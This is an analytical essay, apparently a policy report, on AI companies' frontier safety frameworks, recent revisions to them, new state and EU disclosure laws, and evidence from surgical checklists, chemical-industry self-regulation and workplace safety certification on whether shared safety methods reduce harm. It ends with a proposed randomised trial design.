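| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside specialists will test its safeguards | It may show vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | It will notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency | It "may notify" them |
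| Google DeepMind | It names three internal councils that oversee risk | It refers to an "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | A model is dangerous if it speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | The example and the dates are gone |
| Google DeepMind | No allowance for what competitors do | It can justify a release by how little risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose |

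Neither company clearly explained these changes. Some may reflect experience, and Google DeepMind's update also extended the framework to new risks, such as manipulation. But without a list of changes and reasons, outsiders have to compare the two versions line by line and guess why the company made each change.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 and explained it at length. Under its earlier policy, it committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. Version 3 of the policy drops this commitment. Anthropic also moved protection against theft by the most capable government hackers from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

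Anthropic's main reason is that if it paused while its rivals did not, less careful companies would take the lead. It also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic adds that governments have acted slowly and that some of the strongest security it had envisaged may be impossible for one company to achieve.

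Williams and Freund say the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its commitments, though he accepts that readers could easily think it had bound itself. His description of the text is fair, but it is a poor defence because many people had taken the promise at face value.

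In return, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its overall assessment of the risk and its reasons for going ahead. It also publishes non-binding safety goals and reports its progress on them. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's better ones if the cost is comparable. If Anthropic keeps that promise, good practice will spread to at least one company.

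Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but warmed to it, mainly because of the added transparency. They hope other companies will adopt the Risk Reports, but worry that some will copy only the retreat. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) was harsher, judging that Anthropic had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Exceptions that let a company loosen its safeguards because of competitors already seem to have spread. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency". Its second version, from October 2024, allowed it whenever a rival was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind added its own allowance that September. The companies may not have copied one another,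 since they all face the same competition. But each company's standard now depends partly on the others', so a company that lowers its safeguards makes it easier for the rest to lower theirs.

### Voluntary copying and legal pressure

The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If they are right, laws will matter more than the example set by other companies for the most demanding commitments.

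All twelve frameworks appeared before California's SB 53, the first American state law on the subject, took effect in January 2026, so law does not explain why they exist. Some companies may have anticipated the law, but the Seoul promise is a more likely cause. Legislators seem to have copied the companies, since California, New York and the EU all now ask for documents much like the ones companies were already writing.

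The requirements differ in who receives the information and how they are enforced. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the details of New York's law, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) gives those of the Illinois audits.

| Law or code | What large developers must disclose | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public framework, including how the company sets and tests thresholds for catastrophic risk; incident reports within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, including violations of the company's own framework |
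| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A public framework, from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue; reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two states | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | A framework for the EU's AI Office, with measurable levels of risk | Companies choose whether to sign; signing is one way to show that they comply with the AI Act |

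A company can meet the EU's requirement by sending its framework to officials, which doesn't help small developers learn from it. The American laws make frameworks public, but California can also fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies another legal reason to write vaguely. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead because it was more comprehensive. Legal pressure could explain why the compliance framework covers less, though Anthropic may have just wanted to keep its legal duties separate from its wider plans.

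The *AI Safety Index*, which uses evidence up to June 2026, suggests that legal deadlines have led companies to write fuller documents more than to make firmer commitments. Five of the nine companies in the index have frameworks, and all five published or updated them as the deadlines approached. Reviewers still found few numerical thresholds and little independent oversight, and they graded the frameworks from B- for Anthropic to D for xAI. The other four companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, had not published a framework.

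A separate panel chose the index's grades, but the index uses SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence, so it does not independently confirm SaferAI's results. Of the eight companies in both this edition and the previous one, only Meta improved its overall grade, which covers all areas of safety. The new edition also counts military use and major incidents, so the two sets of grades are not strictly comparable.

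Redaction matters more for the reports that companies write under their frameworks than for the frameworks themselves, which mostly describe procedures. Anthropic may remove text from its Risk Reports to comply with the law, or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. Staff with regular clearance can read the full version, which makes it harder to hide something embarrassing. But Anthropic's policy requires an outside expert to check the redactions only if the model is extremely capable and the company considers the redactions significant. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside its board, has also been able to request an external review. METR's template for smaller developers is even looser and permits redactions to protect "sensitive information and the public interest".

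The Illinois audits could do more than another publication rule, because an auditor can compare a company's documents with its conduct. Their value depends largely on what the auditors examine. Anthropic already has an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its procedures, so a company could pass that kind of audit with safeguards that do not work.

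## Whether shared frameworks reduce harm

For a published safety method to prevent harm, other organisations have to adopt it and use it faithfully, so that what they write describes the real system. Using it then has to change something, such as a design or a launch date, and that change has to prevent accidents or misuse.

A popular and well-designed method can have an effect too small for anyone to notice, because some of the benefit is lost at each step in this chain. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 developers have equally many incidents and 40 of them adopt a template. Twenty of those use it faithfully, and eight of the twenty change something important as a result. If each change prevents a quarter of that developer's incidents, total incidents fall by 2%.

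In machine learning, the evidence gets thinner along the chain.

| Link | What people have measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Inspect's contributors, Apollo's switch to Inspect, the twelve company frameworks | A count of who uses each safety case template |
| Faithful use | A few safety cases that outsiders can read, and the uneven record of companies' voluntary promises | Routine checks of the documents against the systems |
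| Changed design or decision | Single examples, such as the close-range problem that led SMIRK's developers to switch off a component | Comparison with similar teams that did not use the method |
| Less harm | Nothing in the published work on AMLAS, Petri or company frameworks | Incident rates with and without the method |

Mosk's study of Project Glasswing counted real attacks, but it tested early access to a powerful model rather than the use of a published safety method. Surgery, the chemical industry and workplace safety have better data on whether shared frameworks reduce harm.

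### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist resembles a safety template. The operating team confirms some of its 19 items aloud before the anaesthetic, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the room. The team checks, for example, that it has the right patient, that any antibiotics were given within the past hour, and that nobody has left a sponge inside. The checklist and its supporting materials were free online from the start, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *hospital sites demonstrate surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications*.

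Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist at eight hospitals, from a large teaching hospital in Toronto to a rural one in Tanzania with three operating rooms. Each hospital translated the checklist if necessary and adapted it to its own routines. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

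Hospitals adopted the checklist quickly. Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks, and Ontario announced that it would publish each hospital's rate of use. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used the province's health records to compare more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each one introduced a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

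A randomised trial in Norway produced results closer to those of the original study. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, by Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, used a "stepped-wedge" design, in which every group eventually gets the treatment, in random order. Five surgical specialties at two hospitals started using the checklist three to four weeks apart, so some had it while others were still waiting.

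| Study | Deaths | Relative fall | Complications | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 47% | 11.0% to 7.0% | 36% |
| Ontario, before and after | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 8% | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) | 1% |
| Norway, random order | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | About a third | 19.9% to 12.4% | 38% |

The complication rates are not comparable between rows, because the Norwegian trial counted minor complications and most of the Ontario operations were day surgery. The Norwegian death rates also cover only operations where the team completed the whole checklist.

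### Why the results differ

The checklist may have reduced deaths in Ontario even though the result was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. If the small drop was real, it amounted to about 60 fewer deaths in three months, a worthwhile benefit from a one-page checklist. But the study had enough patients to rule out anything like the halving of deaths that had made the checklist famous.

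Both the original study and the Ontario one compared patients before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, so improvements that would have happened anyway could be mistaken for its effects. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year to limit this bias. The bias can't easily explain why the Ontario study found less benefit, because that study used the same design and surgery tends to get safer over time, which would have made the checklist look more effective there too.

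The choice of hospitals matters more. Each of the original eight had a local project leader, the support of its managers and a full-time data collector, and its staff knew that researchers were watching. People often work more carefully when observed (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that an observer in the room made no difference to the results, but staff in unobserved rooms still knew about the study.

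Ontario's results also show how published success stories can mislead. Six of its hospitals had significantly fewer complications after introducing the checklist, and three had significantly more. If the six had published their results and the others had not, readers would have seen six successes and no failures. The published case studies of AMLAS can mislead in the same way.

Supporters of the checklist mostly blame the way Ontario introduced it. In the original study, the researchers told each hospital where its care was falling short, supplied a training video and visited every site. Almost all the Ontario hospitals ran some educational programme, but the province did not require formal team training. The hospitals' self-reported use never dropped below 98% after June 2010. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Some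 Ontario teams plausibly ticked the boxes without discussing the items.

The evidence for other explanations is weaker. Critics said that the Ontario researchers had measured too soon. The researchers had skipped the first three months after each hospital's start date and studied the next three, and longer and shorter periods gave similar results. Including so many low-risk outpatients could have hidden a benefit, but among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was also not significant. Hospitals that wrote their own checklist did not do noticeably better than those that used a standard one, though only nine were known to have written their own.

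*Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) remarked that hardly any of its critics had considered that the checklist might be less effective than the early studies suggested. The remark was fair, because if every failure is blamed on poor implementation, no result could count against the checklist. Defenders of safety cases argue in a similar way when they say that a bad safety case was not a proper one.

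### What the Norwegian trial adds

A lottery set the order in which the Norwegian specialties started, so they could not choose to begin when they felt ready. The fall in complications is therefore better evidence of a real effect than the results of the other two studies. Patients also went home almost a day earlier on average.

The trial still has weaknesses. It randomised only five specialties, and orthopaedic operations rose from 33% of the total before the checklist was introduced to 55% afterwards. Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, but only in an analysis that excluded the 820 operations where the team skipped some or all of the checklist. Excluding them could bias the result in the checklist's favour, because teams are more likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when patients are already more likely to do badly.

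The published rates imply that about 15% of those 820 operations led to complications. That is higher than the 11.5% among operations with a complete checklist, but well below the 19.9% before the checklist was introduced. Using part of the checklist may have helped, or something else may have been improving at the same time.

The eight-hospital study raises a similar puzzle. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges. Across all the hospitals, the share of patients who got all six rose from 34% to 57%, which fits the idea that the checklist saved lives by changing care. But at one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though the share of patients getting all six steps, already 94%, did not improve. Perhaps the team briefings helped, which nobody could measure, or perhaps the cause was something other than the checklist.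 Better compliance with safety steps therefore can't substitute for direct evidence that harm fell.

### The 2019 debate

The two camps argued it out in *The BMJ* in 2019, under the title *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* David Urbach and Justin Dimick said yes. They called the checklist's success "a triumph of selection bias over rigorous implementation science". Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had worked on the original study, said no. (Gawande also earned royalties from writing about checklists, which he declared.)

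Urbach and Dimick disagree most sharply with Haynes and Gawande about South Carolina, where hospitals could join a programme of coaching and team training built around the checklist. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22% at the hospitals that completed the programme, with no similar fall elsewhere. Urbach and Dimick point out that the programme had no overall effect on deaths in the state, and that hospitals able to finish a demanding programme differ from the rest in many ways. Haynes and Gawande accept that such studies may select hospitals that were ready to improve, but reply that even motivated teams need a tool to help them improve.

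Haynes and Gawande's better example is Scotland, where deaths among surgical patients fell by 39% during a national safety programme that emphasised the checklist. Patients who did not have surgery saw no such change, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation. But the programme had other parts, and nobody can say how much of the fall the checklist caused. In England, the health service ordered hospitals to use the checklist with little support. Hospitals recorded very high use, but meaningful use was patchy.

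The checklist seems to prevent some complications when a hospital puts real effort into it, but it probably does not halve deaths in a modern health system. Merely mandating it seems to achieve much less. Even Urbach and Dimick want hospitals to keep using it, because it helps teams work together.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

AI companies' safety frameworks have more in common with Responsible Care, a program the US chemical industry's trade association started in 1989, than with a surgical checklist, which lists what to do in the next few minutes. The chemical industry's reputation had collapsed after several disasters, above all the leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands. Members of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste,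 for instance, but let each company decide by how much. Companies graded their own progress, and the association had not expelled any of them for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. The study weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared facilities of similar size in the same line of business.

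Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. This selection effect (a difference in who joined) probably made the programme look worse than it was. King and Lenox therefore also looked at how fast each company improved. In the simpler analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. When they controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer significant, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The study found no sign that membership sped up improvement, and only weak evidence that membership slowed it down.

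The programme may also have led non-members to improve by raising everyone's expectations, in which case comparing them with members would miss part of its benefit. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), corrected for self-selection and found that plants owned by members produced 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. However, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction.

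The size of that second result depends heavily on the method. To separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joins, the economists used pressure from pollution regulators, which they assumed pushed companies to join but had no other influence on accidents. If companies under that pressure also improved their plants in general, the method counts any resulting drop in accidents as an effect of the programme. When the economists instead matched members with similar non-members, they got 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants, less than a quarter as many.

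Both studies could be right about the direction of the effect they measured. An explosion wrecks the company's plant and kills its workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A voluntary code may work better when it helps companies do what they already have strong reasons to do. If so, shared methods would help AI developers more with preventing embarrassing chatbot answers than with preventing harms to people outside the company.

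A shared framework could also benefit the industry without making the public any safer. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others once the industry had a body to regulate itself. AI companies might similarly value a common framework mainly because it protects them from one another's disasters.

Responsible Care, a code that companies enforced on themselves, made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members at 1,136 facilities before and after that change and found no significant effect on accidents. This is a reason not to assume that adding an auditor to a company's safety commitments will make its products safer. It does not prove that audits are useless,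 however, and Illinois's AI audits will be backed by law.

### Injuries at certified workplaces

OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. Like an AI safety framework, it required organisations to have certain procedures but not a particular safety record. Certified workplaces tend to have fewer injuries, which could be because certification works or because careful employers are more likely to apply.

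Suppose, again with invented numbers, that injuries per 100 workers fell from six to four at certified workplaces and from eight to seven at other workplaces. If the certified workplaces had improved by only one injury, like the rest, they would have had five. Certification therefore accounts for the fall from five to four, or 20%. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Comparing only the later figures, four and seven, would overstate the reduction as 43%, because the certified workplaces were already safer before certification.

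*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) compared American workplaces certified to a safety management standard with similar uncertified ones. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20%.

A Danish study from the same year, *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), found only the first effect. It followed 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety management and 12,297 similar ones that did not. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14% lower than the others' two years before certification, and only 15% lower three years after it.

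These findings may be compatible. If a workplace preparing for certification fixes its worst hazards more than two years before it is certified, the Danish method would count that improvement as part of the baseline. Dyreborg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The studies also covered different countries and counted different injuries. The disagreement hardly matters to a buyer choosing a supplier, because a certificate is a sign of a safer workplace in both studies. But it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to make certification mandatory, because any selection effect would disappear if every workplace had to be certified.

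If companies with good AI safety frameworks turn out to have fewer incidents, the frameworks might be preventing incidents, or the companies' caution might explain both. Requiring a careless company to publish a framework would help only if the frameworks themselves prevent incidents.

### What carries over to machine learning

The lesson that transfers best to AI is that records of use are not reliable evidence of safety. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect compliance with surgical safety checklists but saw little benefit, and the Nimrod aircraft that crashed in 2006 had a signed-off safety case. Counts of downloads, frameworks or completed templates are likewise evidence of adoption, but not of changed practice or reduced harm.

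The studies also suggest that help with using a document matters at least as much as the document itself. The hospitals with the best results had training, feedback and someone responsible for making the checklist work. This is a guess, though a fairly good one, because none of the studies isolated the effect of help by giving everyone the same checklist and coaching only some. If it is right, an organisation that publishes a template without helping people use it is probably leaving out the more useful part. The York team's workshop for SMIRK's developers and SaferAI's work with G42 may have been more useful than the documents involved.

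The size of the benefit from surgical checklists is not a guide to how much AI safety templates will help. Medical researchers had already shown that antibiotics given shortly before surgery prevent infections, so a checklist that got more patients their antibiotics on time was likely to do some good. A developer who fills in a safety case template mostly writes an argument and still has to choose the safeguards. Rules such as OpenAI's policies for teenagers are closer to the surgical checklist, because a developer who uses them gets a filter.

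Surgical checklists also address more stable risks than AI safety frameworks do. People who want to misuse a model can study a framework and look for ways around it, a problem surgeons don't face. AI developers may also replace a model within a year, which makes year-to-year comparisons harder than they are for a hospital.

The biggest difference is that researchers in the eight-hospital study could count the harm. One patient in nine had a major complication before the checklist, so fewer than 4,000 patients in each period were enough to measure its effect. The frontier safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched has a target of less than a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe a year, and no study of incident rates could show whether a template had helped meet it. For the most severe risks, researchers will have to settle for evidence about earlier links in the causal chain, such as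 whether specialists find it harder to break the safeguards.

### A study that researchers could run

For ordinary AI products, researchers could measure each step from the sharing of a framework to any reduction in harm. The best candidates are products that fail often enough to give researchers a useful number of failures to compare, such as customer-service chatbots, content filters and software that reads medical scans. There are too few frontier developers for a trial, and they differ too much from one another.

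A trial might recruit 40 companies that make similar chatbots and use the Norwegian design. For the first three months, all 40 would carry on as usual while the researchers collected data. The researchers would then randomly assign the companies to four groups of ten. One group would start using the template immediately and another every three months after that, with the same training for each. By the end of the fifteenth month, every company would have used the template for at least three months. Recruitment should be easier because no company would be left out.

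The researchers would collect evidence on each link:

- **Faithful use.** An assessor would pick ten statements from each completed template and check them against the product. If the document says that a filter covers Spanish, the assessor would try it in Spanish.
- **Changed decisions.** Companies would log every change to the product and the reason for it from the first day of the trial, so that the researchers could compare the periods with and without the template.
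- **Safer systems.** Outside testers would attack each product for a fixed number of hours, before and after its company started using the template. They would not see the company's documents or know which group it was in.
- **Less harm.** Researchers would take a random sample of real conversations, with personal details removed, and have people and AI models mark the harmful failures without knowing the dates.

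Sampling conversations is better than asking companies to report their own incidents, because staff using a good template might notice failures they used to miss, and reported incidents would then rise as the product got safer. King and Lenox had a similar worry about chemical companies that measured their emissions more carefully than others.

The researchers would need about 350,000 conversations with the template and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in a failure that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. That is feasible if AI models do most of the marking and people check a portion. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations would require about 350 million in each condition, so the trial should concentrate on common failures. Both figures assume that conversations are independent, but conversations with the same chatbot share its faults. The real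 trial would therefore need more conversations, and 40 companies might be too few. A small pilot would show how much the companies vary.

The main analysis should count every company from its assigned starting date, even if it never opened the template. Leaving out the companies that ignored it would repeat the mistake of judging a surgical checklist only by the operations where somebody completed it. The researchers could then examine each causal link separately. Haugen, Wæhle and colleagues (2019) took a similar approach in *Causal analysis of world health organizationʼs surgical safety checklist implementation quality*, which set out to test whether better use of the checklist led to better care and then to fewer complications.

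If the template were already public, companies waiting for their turn could download it, and the difference between the groups would shrink. The researchers could run the trial before publication, or give everyone the template and use the lottery to decide who gets training and support. The second version would measure only the effect of training and support, but that would still be useful because publishers have to decide whether to pay for support.

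The trial also has to happen before the template becomes compulsory. Haugen and colleagues noted that researchers could no longer run a randomised trial of the surgical checklist in countries such as Britain, where it was already national policy and no hospitals without it were left for comparison. A government that plans to require a safety template from its AI suppliers could easily avoid this problem by assigning each supplier a random start date.
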